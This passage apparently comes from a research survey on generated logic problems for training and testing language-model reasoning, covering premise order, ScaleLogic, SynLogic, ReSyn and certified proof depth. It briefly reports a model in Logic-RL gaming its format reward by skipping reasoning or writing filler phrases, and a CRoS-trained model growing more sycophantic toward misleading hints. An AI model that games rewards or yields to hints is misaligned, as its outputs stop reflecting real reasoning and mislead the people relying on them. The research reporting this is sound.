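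FOLIO's writers sometimes avoided the problem by repeating names. In one story about an American politician, four premises in a row use the name Walter Folger Brown. But the procedure published by He and colleagues shuffles every FOLIO story without checking for pronouns or other links between sentences, so some of the shuffled copies may have wrong labels.

Stories about events are harder still. In one of the reordered mathematics problems from Chen and colleagues, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills. After getting home, he spends half of the remaining bills, triples his money and changes it all into $5 bills. His loss of 10 bills "while getting home" appears in the next sentence but happened before the spending, so he ends up with 240 bills. All four models solved the original version but failed on this one. In one published answer, the model subtracted the 10 bills at the end and got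 290.

That is a fair question for a careful reader, but a random shuffle could easily produce a question with no clear answer. Chen and colleagues discarded problems that could not be reordered without changing the answer, such as those that narrate a series of events. They reordered the rest by hand, making small changes to the wording. Augmenting natural text properly would take similar care, so shuffling would save much less effort.

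### Order and wording in newer models

Premise order is less of a problem for some current models. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, described a line of 4 to 1,024 people with statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", then asked about the two people at the ends. The models had to answer yes or no without writing out any reasoning. Jiang and Zhai reshuffled the premises, reworded them ("Bob is behind Amy"), or did both:

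| Version of the problem | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt sent again | 93.4 | 95.0 |
| Premises reshuffled | 93.2 | 93.6 |
| All premises reworded | 84.1 | 82.4 |
| Reworded and reshuffled | 84.1 | 82.9 |

Reshuffling alone changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points, while rewording every premise lowered it by another 9 to 11. For these models, training data with varied wording seems more useful than data with varied order.

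This doesn't contradict the 2024 results, because Jiang and Zhai compared one random premise order with another, whereas Chen and colleagues found the large drop between the forward order and everything else. The questions also don't require the model to chain premises together. The person at the front of the line is never behind anyone, so a single premise about either end person settles the answer. Finally, averages can stay stable while individual answers change. GPT-4.1 changed its answer 7.4% of the time when the premises were reshuffled, compared with 3.6% when it received the same prompt twice.

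Written reasoning removed nearly all of the remaining difference. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 scored 99.9% on the original problems and 99.4% on partly reworded and reshuffled ones.

Premise order can still affect accuracy on harder problems, even in a model that reasons at length. In *RiddleBench* (2025), shuffling the clues lowered QwQ-32B's accuracy from 42.5% to 35.8% on puzzles about family relationships and from 17.7% to 14.0% on seating arrangements. Reordering can also help models avoid tempting mistakes. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that most models committed fewer fallacies when the premises were reversed, an effect psychologists also see in people.

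Jiang and Zhai found a case where order acted as a surface cue. Their prompts list everyone's names, and an early version of the generator listed them in the order of the line, which gave away the answer. A Qwen3.5-9B model fine-tuned on this data was at least 99% accurate at every length up to 2,048 people. Once the names were in random order, its accuracy on the original wording fell to 62.3%, about five points above the same model without fine-tuning. A generator that shuffles everything from the start avoids this kind of cue, whether or not it also adds shuffled copies.

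They also tested whether training on matched versions of a problem transfers to new vocabulary. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on pairs that differed in wording and premise order, using six relations such as seniority and time of arrival. The model reached 100% on those relations. On "in front of" and "behind", which were not in the training data, it scored 54.5% on the original versions and 56.6% on the altered ones, about the same as before training. This is direct evidence against easy transfer, though only for fine-tuning on answers to one simple kind of question. Reinforcement learning on other relations raised the same two scores to 81.2% and 75.1%, but it used 19 relations and a different training budget, so the two methods aren't directly comparable.

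A model that gives the same answer for every order may still keep track of the order internally. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave 16 small models lists of rules such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2 and asked for G(F(3)). Each of 100 problems appeared in the same 50 orders. Tao then measured how far apart the models' internal states were for different orders, relative to how much they varied between problems in the same order. The more accurate models separated the orders more clearly, with rank correlations of 0.86, 0.73 and 0.62 in three versions of the task. The weakest correlation became inconclusive after Tao allowed for model size, and none of them shows that tracking order causes better reasoning. Still, the results suggest that training a model to erase all information about order could be a mistake. A model that has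 to find the next rule in a shuffled list may need to represent where each rule is.

### The order of the model's own reasoning

*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shuffled the lines of reasoning that models had already written, rather than the premises or training solutions, then had the same models answer immediately. On competition mathematics, scores fell by less than half a point. The paper's broader claim that line order hardly matters in any domain is too strong, because OLMo-3.1-32B's score on programming problems fell from 55.9% to 46.3%.

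The mathematics result is also less surprising given that the finished reasoning usually contains the answer, which the model often only has to find. Masking the answer wherever it appeared lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 91.3% to 73.3%, and shuffling the lines as well lowered it only to 71.3%. The surrounding calculations evidently helped the model a lot in any order. This does not mean that a model could have produced the steps out of order, since it needed the earlier results to write the later ones.

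Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, turned this kind of scrambling into a training signal. Their concern was that reinforcement learning rewards a correct answer even if the model never used the reasoning it wrote. For each response, a frozen copy of the model measures how probable the answer is after the original reasoning and after two scrambled versions, chosen to have a tau of at most 0.3 where possible. The score is

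F = ℓ(original) − average of ℓ(scrambled),

where ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. If each token has probability 0.9 after the original and 0.6 after both scrambles, F is ln(0.9/0.6), or 0.41. Among several correct responses to the same question, those with higher F earn a bonus and those with lower F incur a penalty. Incorrect responses get neither.

Yu and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on five others. On those five, the model averaged 46.8% with the new reward, compared with 41.8% when they rewarded only correct answers and proper formatting. Both versions scored 34.5% on new puzzles of the two kinds used for training. The new reward therefore seems to have helped with transfer to other tasks, although the five-point lead is 25 problems out of 500.

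This is compatible with step shuffling, even though step shuffling trains a model to accept several orders as equally good. He and colleagues keep every step after the ones it needs, while Yu and colleagues try to break that arrangement. But without a dependency graph, Yu and colleagues' reward can't distinguish an argument whose order is flexible from one the model ignored. For instance, the proof that Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey can rule out the other five types in any order. Scrambling those steps should barely affect the answer's probability, so the proof would rank low even though it needs them all.

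The reward also had side effects. When a misleading hint changed the model's answer, the model disclosed using the hint 34.0% of the time, up from 18.8% with the ordinary reward. But its score for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with such hints, rose from 0.139 to 0.218, and it more often attempted questions it should have declined.

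## ScaleLogic: reinforcement learning on generated proofs

Most reinforcement learning on logic problems rewards only a correct final answer, which is a simpler reward than the one CRoS uses. The generator still builds each problem around a proof, but the model is never given that proof.

### Learning from right and wrong answers

Many of these experiments use an algorithm called GRPO or a close variant called DAPO. Both compare a group of responses that the model writes to the same problem. If response i earns the reward Rᵢ, usually 1 or 0, its advantage is:

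Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group).

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose two of eight responses are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call the all-wrong case a blind spot, because the problems a model cannot solve are the ones it most needs to learn from. Generated logic problems suit this kind of training partly because a program can adjust their difficulty to avoid both extremes.

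### Knights, knaves and 35 kinds of puzzle

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on fewer than 5,000 Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In one puzzle, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave and both halves of his statement would be false. That would make the "if and only if" true, but a knave can't say anything true. So Zoey is a knave, her statement is false, and Oliver is a knight.

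A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 1.5, with another point gained or lost for the format. The model exploited early versions of the format rule by skipping its reasoning or filling the space with phrases such as "thinking process here", until the researchers tightened the rule.

The training puzzles had three to seven people. Average accuracy rose from 19% to 89% on puzzles with two to eight people, and from 1% to 67% on the eight-person puzzles. Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy of the model on its own correct answers. They measured memorization as the share of training puzzles that a model solved but got wrong after a small change, such as reordering the statements. Fine-tuning quickly raised this share and only slightly improved accuracy on new puzzles, while reinforcement learning improved accuracy much more with little or no extra memorization.

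The puzzle-trained model's scores also rose by 125% on AIME and 38% on AMC, two American mathematics competitions. These are relative gains from a low starting point. A closely related Qwen model scores about 6% on AIME, and a 125% gain on that score would add about eight percentage points.

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *SynLogic*, used 35 kinds of puzzle, including Sudoku, ciphers and bracket matching, each with its own answer checker. They made the puzzles hard enough that ordinary chat models failed at least half the time, but not so hard that strong reasoning models failed ten times in a row. Their most useful experiment compared two copies of Qwen2.5-32B trained for the same number of steps, one on mathematics and programming and the other on a mixture that also included SynLogic puzzles:

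| Test | Mathematics and programming | With SynLogic |
|---|---|---|
| BBEH (a harder version of BIG-Bench Hard) | 18.5 | 28.6 |
| KOR-Bench (puzzles with unfamiliar rules) | 58.6 | 65.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.5 | 40.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 34.5 | 35.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.2 | 57.5 |

The two large gains are on logic benchmarks from which SynLogic took some of its task types, although none of the test problems appear in the training data. The other gains are only one or two points. Still, replacing some of the mathematics and programming problems with puzzles did not lower the scores in either subject.

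### One intact proof among several broken ones

Wang and colleagues released ScaleLogic in May 2026 to let researchers control how deep a proof must be and which kinds of inference it uses. Knights and Knaves and Sudoku have difficulty settings, but they don't control either of these. Each ScaleLogic problem gives several candidate conclusions, exactly one of which follows from the listed facts and rules.

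The generator builds a proof tree for each candidate, working backward from the conclusion to the facts. Here is an example with two candidates and a depth of 2:

| | Tree for "Charlie is young" | Tree for "Charlie is rough" |
|---|---|---|
| Top rule | If Charlie is kind and calm, he is young. | If Charlie is loud and brave, he is rough. |
| Next rules | If Charlie is blue, he is kind. If Charlie is tall, he is calm. | If Charlie is big, he is loud. If Charlie is quick, he is brave. |
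| Facts | Charlie is blue. Charlie is tall. | Charlie is big. Charlie is quick. |

Depth is the number of rule applications in the longest chain, as in ProofWriter, so both trees have depth 2, even though each proof applies three rules.

The program then leaves one tree intact and corrupts one randomly chosen premise in each of the others. If it deletes "Charlie is quick", nothing shows that Charlie is brave, so "Charlie is rough" no longer follows. In logics with "not", it can instead change the premise to "Charlie is not quick". Each new premise uses properties that appear nowhere else, so every statement has only one derivation, and a single corruption breaks it.

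Finally, the program inserts up to five distracting rules and shuffles everything. One distractor might be "If Charlie is polite, he is brave", where nothing establishes that he is polite. The real problems have four candidates by default and use random five-letter strings in place of adjectives. Wang and colleagues used the solver Z3 to check 1,000 problems from every configuration, and all the labels were correct.

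This design addresses the surface cue that misled BERT on SimpleLogic, where the number of rules predicted the label. All four candidates share the same text, so its total length can't be used to tell them apart. A weaker cue could remain, since deleting a premise makes a broken tree one sentence shorter.

### The cost of depth

ScaleLogic has five logics, each adding one feature to the previous one. A rule with "or" in its conclusion, such as "If Charlie is blue, he is kind or loud", doesn't establish either property by itself, so the generator adds premises that either rule out "loud" or show that "loud" leads to the same conclusion as "kind". With "for all", problems involve two people, and the same general rule can apply to both.

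Wang and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, for each logic and maximum depth D. They counted the training steps T that each copy took to answer 90% of new problems correctly. In every logic, the results closely fit a power law:

T = a · D^γ.

The constant a cancels out when the depth doubles: a(2D)^γ / aD^γ = 2^γ. The exponent γ therefore determines how much more training the deeper problems need:

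| Logic | New kind of rule | γ | Cost of doubling the depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implication only | If Charlie is blue, he is kind. | 1.05 | 2.1 times |
| Adds "and" | If Charlie is blue and tall, he is kind. | 1.67 | 3.2 times |
| Adds "not" | If Charlie is blue, he is not loud. | 1.77 | 3.4 times |
| Adds "or" | If Charlie is blue, he is kind or loud. | 2.11 | 4.3 times |
| Adds "for all" | Anyone who is blue is kind. | 2.60 | 6.1 times |

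In the simplest logic, each extra level of depth adds about the same number of training steps, because the model only has to follow the chain one step further. In the richest, doubling the depth takes about six times as many training steps. The difference in computation is larger, because the model also writes longer responses to harder problems. When computation is measured in arithmetic operations, γ ranges from 1.44 to 3.12, so doubling the depth takes about 2.7 times as many operations in the simplest logic and 8.7 times as many in the richest.

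Prompt length doesn't explain the pattern, although richer logics do produce longer prompts. The model learned problems of depth 96 in the simplest logic, with prompts of about 3,000 tokens, in 80 steps, but took 98 steps to learn problems of depth 8 in the richest logic, which average 744 tokens. The extra words don't explain it either, since the exponent hardly changed when Wang and colleagues added empty phrases such as "and True" and "or False" to the simplest rules. The larger Qwen3-8B gave the same ordering, with exponents from 0.99 to 2.53, as did Ministral3-3B on the three logics they tested.

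The power law is less certain for much deeper problems. In the richest logic, it was fitted to depths from 4 to 14, and most of the runs used a single random seed. It fits this range better than exponential growth does, but a curve can look like a power law over a short range and deviate from one beyond it.

Small transformers trained from scratch had increasingly failed to learn search as the graphs grew. Wang and colleagues infer from their own results that such failures aren't inherent in the transformer design. That is plausible, but Qwen3-4B is far larger than those models, has already learned from a huge amount of text, and can write out its search.

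### Starting with easier proofs

The mixture of depths in the training data also affects the cost. Using the logic with "and", Wang and colleagues compared three ways of training for a maximum depth D. The curriculum began at depth 8 and added four levels whenever recent training accuracy reached 70%:

| Training problems | γ | Cost of doubling the depth |
|---|---|---|
| Curriculum, gradually deeper | 1.33 | 2.5 times |
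| Uniform, all depths from 1 to D | 1.70 | 3.2 times |
| Only depth D | 2.36 | 5.1 times |

With the curriculum, the models began writing long chains of reasoning at about the same stage of training at every target depth. With the other two methods, they began later when the target depth was greater.

Lucky guesses probably make the hardest-only method worse. With four candidates, the chance that eight random guesses are all wrong is 0.75⁸, or about 10%, so even a model that can't reason will usually have at least one response rewarded. But its rewarded responses are no better reasoned than the others. On easier problems, sound reasoning can be rewarded more often than guessing.

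Xie and colleagues found that a curriculum made little practical difference on Knights and Knaves. Their model solved 40% of the three-person puzzles before training, so their ordinary training mixture included enough easy problems for it to start learning from.

Training transfers to deeper proofs, but in the richest logic accuracy falls to chance at about three times the training depth. At depth 28, twice the greatest training depth, the trained model answered 40% of the problems correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Of six general-purpose models that had no special training, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, only Qwen3.5-397B did as well. Wang and colleagues allowed responses four times as long as in training, so the decline isn't simply due to responses being cut off.

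### From invented logic to mathematics

Supervised training on FLD×2 had raised Llama's mathematics scores by about three points. Wang and colleagues found larger gains with reinforcement learning, although ScaleLogic contains no mathematics and its predicates have no meaning. These are Qwen3-4B's scores after the best run in the simplest logic and the best run in the richest:

| Test | Untrained | Implication only | Richest logic |
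|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 83.9 | 86.2 | 91.5 |
| AMC 2023 | 65.0 | 70.3 | 80.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 21.7 | 28.8 | 43.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 20.0 | 21.3 | 31.3 |
| Minerva (technical problems) | 40.2 | 41.3 | 43.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 53.3 | 55.1 | 64.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.6 | 42.6 | 48.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, science and engineering | 68.5 | 70.6 | 77.0 |
| Average | 49.39 | 52.00 | 60.05 |

More than half of the average gain comes from AMC and the two AIME exams, which together have only 100 problems. But the model also gained 7.6 points on MATH-500 and 11.1 on OlympiadBench, so luck on those 100 problems can't explain the whole gain. Qwen3-8B's average rose by a similar amount, from 50.93% to 60.53%.

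The run with the richest logic also lasted longest, at 414 steps, so Wang and colleagues made two fairer comparisons. With depth matched at 12 (16 for the simplest logic, which was too easy at 12), the gains over the untrained model rose steadily from 0.49 points with implication only to 8.10 with the richest logic. With training matched at about 100 steps, the gains rose from 2.32 to 6.33 points, so the logic makes a difference beyond the number of steps. The second comparison isn't perfectly even, because steps with longer responses take more computation and give the model more practice at reasoning at length.

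Training on other logic problems can produce much of the same benefit. Wang and colleagues gave the same model a similar amount of training on satisfiability problems, and its average score reached 54.1%, compared with 55.7% for ScaleLogic at depth 8. ScaleLogic had a clearer advantage as problems got harder, since deeper problems kept raising the score while larger satisfiability problems stopped helping.

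### Did the model learn anything new?

One objection is that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities a model already has. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) supports this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training only makes good answers more frequent, the original model should catch up when both get many attempts. The study found that the original models could already sometimes produce the reasoning seen in the trained models, and that training often narrowed the range of reasoning a model could produce.

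ScaleLogic's results don't rule out this explanation. When each problem is attempted eight times, the published scores average about 67% over the eight tests for the original model and 76% for the best trained one. The trained model still leads after eight attempts, but it might not after 256. The original model's 67% is also higher than the trained model's single-attempt average of 60%, so the original model could already solve many of the problems the trained model now solves reliably, if given eight attempts.

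Pass@k is very weak evidence of reasoning ability on multiple-choice tests. Eight random guesses among four options include the right one 90% of the time, so a high pass@k on ScaleLogic or GPQA could come from varied guessing.

Wang and colleagues instead trained copies of the model in other ways, using the depth-8 problems from the richest logic and a matched budget. One copy learned from correct written proofs. Two others used reinforcement learning with rewards unrelated to correctness: one received rewards for the required answer format, and the other received them at random. The last two columns below are logic tests from outside ScaleLogic, namely ordering puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard and ZebraLogic's grid puzzles:

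| Training | New ScaleLogic problems | Eight benchmarks | Ordering puzzles | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 49.4 | 84.6 | 64.7 |
| Written proofs | 97.3 | 24.1 | 35.9 | 4.1 |
| Reward for format | 37.4 | 49.4 | 85.2 | 62.5 |
| Random reward | 32.2 | 48.1 | 84.0 | 61.5 |
| Reward for correct answers | 90.3 | 55.7 | 93.4 | 75.1 |

The model trained on proofs did best on ScaleLogic and worst on everything else. Part of its sharp drop elsewhere must come from failing to give usable answers, because it scored 9.2% on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would get 25%. It also learned from short proofs at ten times the reinforcement run's learning rate, and Wang and colleagues describe no protection against forgetting like the one used for FLD×2. The comparison is strong evidence against this way of training on proofs, but a gentler version might have done much better.

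The two unrelated rewards are more convincing controls. They show that the gains depended on rewarding correct answers, not on practice with the format or the general effects of reinforcement learning. However, they don't settle the objection, because rewarding correct answers could also bring out an existing ability.

Qwen3-4B has a "thinking" mode for long reasoning, which Wang and colleagues left off. During training on the depth-8 problems, its average response grew from 1,700 to 5,600 tokens, so the model may partly have recovered the long reasoning it could already do in thinking mode. Wang and colleagues did not compare the trained model with the original model in thinking mode.

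One MATH-500 problem illustrates the change in habits. The task is to count the integers k from −500 to 500 for which the equation log(kx) = 2 log(x + 2) has exactly one solution. The equation reduces to a quadratic. The original model counted only the cases where the quadratic has a single root and answered 2. It failed in all eight attempts. The trained model also counted the cases where the quadratic has two roots but only one is allowed, which include every negative k, and got the correct answer of 501 in seven of eight attempts. The model could presumably do the algebra before training, since ScaleLogic doesn't teach any, but it began looking for a second case only after training.

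By the end of training, the written reasoning in responses with correct answers was also mostly sound, even though the reward did not depend on it. Wang and colleagues used a theorem prover to check 1,768 such ScaleLogic responses. It confirmed 94.6% of the statements in them, and in 89.4% of the responses the earlier statements were enough to establish the answer.

Cai and colleagues tested how to get past the limits of the original model. Across five models and three mathematics tests, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 0.5 points on average. They then trained in three rounds. In each round, they found problems near or just beyond the model's limit, fine-tuned the model on a teacher model's solutions to 20 of them, and continued with reinforcement learning. This raised the share to 9.8 points above that of the original models. The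 objection therefore seems right about ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics, but a model can get past its original limit if it also trains on a few worked solutions.

### Fictional facts and real questions

Mathematics problems are self-contained, like logic problems. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested transfer to questions about ordinary text. Each question comes with several paragraphs, and answering it requires combining facts from at least two of them while ignoring the rest.

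They trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 10,000 problems from one of four generators. One produces Knights and Knaves puzzles, another family trees, and a third arithmetic word problems. The fourth, PhantomWiki, writes encyclopedia-style articles about invented people and asks questions such as "Who is the nephew of a friend of the person who likes birdwatching?" Every fact is fictional, so the models couldn't learn anything that would directly answer a real question.

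All four kinds of training improved scores on five sets of real questions. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, improved by 56% to 131% relative to its original scores after training on PhantomWiki. PhantomWiki is the closest generator to the real task because it also requires looking things up across documents, so transfer from the Knights and Knaves puzzles is more surprising.

Kabra and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on worked solutions, using the arithmetic problems. These are the scores on HotpotQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, where 1 would mean that every answer matched the reference exactly:

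| Model | Untrained | Format reward only | Worked solutions | Reward for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

The result is clear for the smaller model, but for the larger one, Qwen3-1.7B, rewarding only the format produced more than half of the gain, and the rest is about the size of the statistical error. Kabra and colleagues' conclusion that all of the transfer in the Qwen3 models comes from learning to combine facts is therefore too strong for Qwen3-1.7B. Format mattered far more for an older model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, whose score rose from 0.02 to 0.43 with the format reward alone.

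Tests that list the intermediate answers to each question give better evidence that the reasoning improved. As training went on, Qwen3-0.6B's written reasoning contained more of those intermediate answers, although the reward never checked them. Training directly on real questions still worked better than training on any of the fictional data, so the main reasons to use generated problems here are their low cost and unlimited supply.

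### Letting a model write the generators

Designing every generator by hand limits the variety of problems. ReSyn, from He and colleagues, uses a language model to design them instead. Starting from about 100 keywords, such as "graph coloring" and "truth table", Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented tasks and wrote a program for each one that generates problems and checks answers. One task is to find the route across a grid of numbers that has the lowest total. The model then reviewed the programs, and the pipeline discarded tasks that didn't get harder as their difficulty setting increased. It kept 418 tasks, about 12 times as many as SynLogic has.

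He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 16,000 of the resulting problems. Its score rose from 65.9% to 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard, from 82.3% to 91.4% on grade-school mathematics, and from 9.8% to 14.0% on AIME 2024. When the BIG-Bench Hard prompts included three worked examples, the gain shrank from 9.3 points to 2.8, so examples could supply much of the same benefit as the training. Some of the keywords also came from BIG-Bench Hard's own tasks. On the harder BBEH, the score rose from 11.2% to 14.3%, only slightly above the 13.1% achieved by always giving each task's most common answer.

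Having Claude write programs instead of answers made the data more reliable. The trained model scored 68.8% on BIG-Bench Hard when Claude supplied the reference answers itself, 74.9% when Claude wrote code to compute them, and 75.2% when it wrote code to check them. A program that checks answers can be much easier to write correctly than one that finds them, as with Sudoku.

He and colleagues also varied the number of tasks while keeping the total number of problems the same. The trained model scored 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard with 400 tasks, 69.9% with 100 and 71.2% with 25. The largest collection was clearly the best, but the smallest beat the middle one, which suggests that the choice of tasks can matter as much as the number.

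## Certified problems: what datasets require and which mixtures transfer

FLD×2, ProverQA and ScaleLogic have a setting for proof length, but it controls only the proof that the program builds. A problem may have other proofs, some of them shorter. Juran and colleagues wrote software that finds the steps that all proofs of a problem share. They used it to audit existing datasets and to generate problems in which every planned step is unavoidable, then tested whether such problems make better training data.

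### Steps that every proof must take

A step here is one use of a rule on particular premises to reach a particular conclusion. Juran and colleagues call a step mandatory if it occurs in every proof of the hypothesis, so that forbidding it makes the hypothesis unprovable. The certified depth of a problem is its number of mandatory steps. Any single proof contains all the mandatory steps, so a program can find this number without listing every proof. It finds one proof, forbids each of its steps in turn, and checks whether it can still prove the hypothesis.

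With the premises a, a → b, b → c, c → d, d → e and e → f and the hypothesis f, the planted proof applies modus ponens five times, deriving b, c, d, e and f. If modus ponens is the only rule, this is the only proof, so all five steps are mandatory. Adding hypothetical syllogism, which combines a → b and b → c into a → c, lets a reasoner merge implications before using them. For example, it could derive a → f first and then apply modus ponens once.

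Every proof now joins neighbouring items in the row of six premises until only f remains. Six items in a row can be bracketed in 42 ways, so there are 42 proofs. (Two implications give 2 proofs, three give 5, and four give 14.) All 42 take five steps and use all six premises, but no step occurs in all of them. The certified depth is 0, even though the shortest proof is as long as before.

A problem with a certified depth of 0 is therefore not always easy. Some are easy because the hypothesis is already a premise or follows in a single step that several rules allow. In others, such as this chain, the same premises can be combined in many ways, which Juran and colleagues call re-routing. A problem can also be over-determined, meaning several different sets of premises each prove the hypothesis.

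Adding a rule to a calculus can create new proofs but can't remove old ones, so it can make a mandatory step avoidable but never the reverse. Certified depth therefore stays the same or falls as rules are added. A finding that steps are optional is also stronger than a finding that they are mandatory, because the latter holds only for the stated rules. When Juran and colleagues added rules that fuse two steps into one, the average certified depth of their own problems fell from 11.1 to 8.7, although the ranking of the problems stayed similar.

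### Auditing the datasets

These are the averages for several datasets, with the share of problems that have no mandatory step:

| Dataset | Stated depth | Smallest proof | Mandatory steps | No mandatory step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, depth 5 | 5 | 5.05 | 4.74 | 0.7% |
| FLD×2, depth 5 | 5 | 3.08 | 2.08 | 18% |
| FLD×2, all depths | 2.0 | 1.65 | 0.98 | 40% |
| ZebraLogic, single cells | not stated | at most 3.48 | 0.84 | 71% |

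Almost all of ProofWriter's stated depth is unavoidable, but a smaller share of FLD×2's is, for several reasons. Part of the shortfall comes from how steps are counted, because applying a general statement to an individual counts as a step in FLD×2 but not in the audit. Without those steps, the stated depth is 4.35. About half of the depth-5 problems also have a shorter proof than the stated one, and even the shortest proofs contain steps that a reasoner can avoid by using a different proof. The audit left out the 35% of depth-5 problems that its calculus couldn't derive, such as those that need a temporary assumption.

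The figures for the two datasets are not fully comparable because Juran and colleagues used a different calculus for each. The ProofWriter calculus only applies rules to facts, as ProofWriter's own proofs do, while the FLD×2 calculus includes hypothetical syllogism, which merges rules. If ProofWriter's rules could also be merged, many of its chains would lose mandatory steps, as the chain from a to f did. The low figure for FLD×2 is more robust, since adding contraposition, one of FLD×2's own rules, lowered it further, from 2.08 to 1.37.

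An average FLD×2 problem has only about one mandatory step. This may partly explain why Llama kept most of its gain when Morishita and colleagues trained it on single-step problems, although the full corpus also supplied longer written proofs to imitate.

For datasets whose rules they hadn't modelled, Juran and colleagues counted premises instead of steps. They used a solver to search for minimal sets of premises, which give the label but stop doing so if any premise is removed. Qi and colleagues had designed ProverGen so that each fact and rule would contribute directly to the reasoning. The premises cited in ProverQA's proofs were always sufficient, but a smaller set was enough in 8% of the easy problems, 30% of the medium ones and 54% of the hard ones.

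FOLIO has a smaller share of unnecessary premises than FLD×2. In the version that Brunello and colleagues corrected, establishing the label takes 4.1 of the 6.6 premises on average, or about 62%, compared with roughly a quarter in FLD×2. In 93% of the problems, only one minimal set of premises is enough to establish the label. The FOLIO figures come from 112 problems, all of them entailments or contradictions.

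*LogicGraph* (2026) adds redundancy deliberately. Its program builds one chain of reasoning, then adds new premises that give further support to an intermediate conclusion. The audit confirmed that this works as intended, and none of the largest problems has a premise that every proof needs.

The same method works for plans. In Blocksworld, where a model must plan how to stack blocks, every successful plan must include 84% of the actions in the shortest one. Mystery Blocksworld has the same structure but renames everything. Older models solved up to 62.6% of the ordinary version but under 5% of the renamed one, so even an exact measure of structure can miss most of what makes a problem hard for a model.

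Tests of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, can also require less depth than their questions state. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" The question has four levels of belief, but if all four people watched the cake being moved together, that one event is enough to answer it. In the existing Hi-ToM benchmark, only 2.5% of the four-level questions needed a separate event for each level. On new questions that met this requirement, GPT-6 Sol's accuracy fell from 92.0% at one level to 32.5% at four when it answered without written reasoning.

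### The word "not" in ProofWriter

ProofWriter's depth is sound, but a surface cue, negation in the hypothesis, strongly predicts its labels. In the test problems that Juran and colleagues used, the hypothesis is negated in 96% of contradictions and 7% of entailments. A program that ignores the premises and answers "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "not" would get 96% of the contradictions and 93% of the entailments right, an average of 94.5%.

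The cue probably comes from adapting RuleTaker's questions to the open-world assumption. Clark and colleagues had balanced the false negated hypotheses, made from proved facts, with true ones made from unproved facts. When Tafjord and colleagues switched assumptions, the hypotheses made from unproved facts became neutral, so they no longer balanced the true and false labels.

The cue can't identify neutral problems, so it isn't enough for a high score on all three labels. But it makes ProofWriter a poor test of transfer, because any training data in which contradictions tend to contain "not" could raise a model's score without improving its reasoning.

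### Building and checking a certified problem

The simplest way to get problems with only mandatory steps would be to generate many and keep the good ones. This becomes wasteful as proofs get longer. When Juran and colleagues generated propositional problems with 30 steps in the usual way, only 5% of them needed every step. Their program, ProofPlant, avoids known shortcuts while it builds the proof:

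1. The user requests a label, the rules or proof shape to use, and the distractors.
2. ProofPlant starts from the conclusion and works backward, choosing a rule to support each statement. It keeps a list of patterns that always allow a shortcut, and rejects any choice that would complete one.
3. It fills in the names and properties and adds the distractors.
4. A solver determines the label.
5. ProofPlant finds the mandatory steps. It normally accepts the problem only if every planned step is mandatory and the steps have the requested shape.
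6. If it finds a shortcut, it works out the general pattern, adds that to the list and tries again.

The list for propositional logic has only six patterns. One is a modus ponens that takes its fact from another modus ponens, since hypothetical syllogism always gives another way to reach the same conclusion. As long as the calculus includes hypothetical syllogism, ProofPlant can't produce a plain chain like the one about Charlie, so anyone who wants to teach such chains has to leave that rule out.

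Here is one of its problems, slightly reworded:

- Either Nora is happy or Kenji is calm.
- Jonas studies law.
- If Tara drinks tea, Grace is busy.
- Grace is not busy.
- If Jonas studies law, then this rule holds: if Tara doesn't drink tea, Nora isn't happy and Bob is tired.
- Hypothesis: Kenji is calm.

The proof has five steps. Grace isn't busy, so Tara doesn't drink tea. Jonas studies law, so the rule about Tara holds. It follows that Nora isn't happy and Bob is tired. In particular, Nora isn't happy, so Kenji is calm. One modus ponens still provides a premise for another, but that premise is a rule instead of a fact, so hypothetical syllogism can't bypass it. This is the only minimal proof in the calculus, and all five steps are required.

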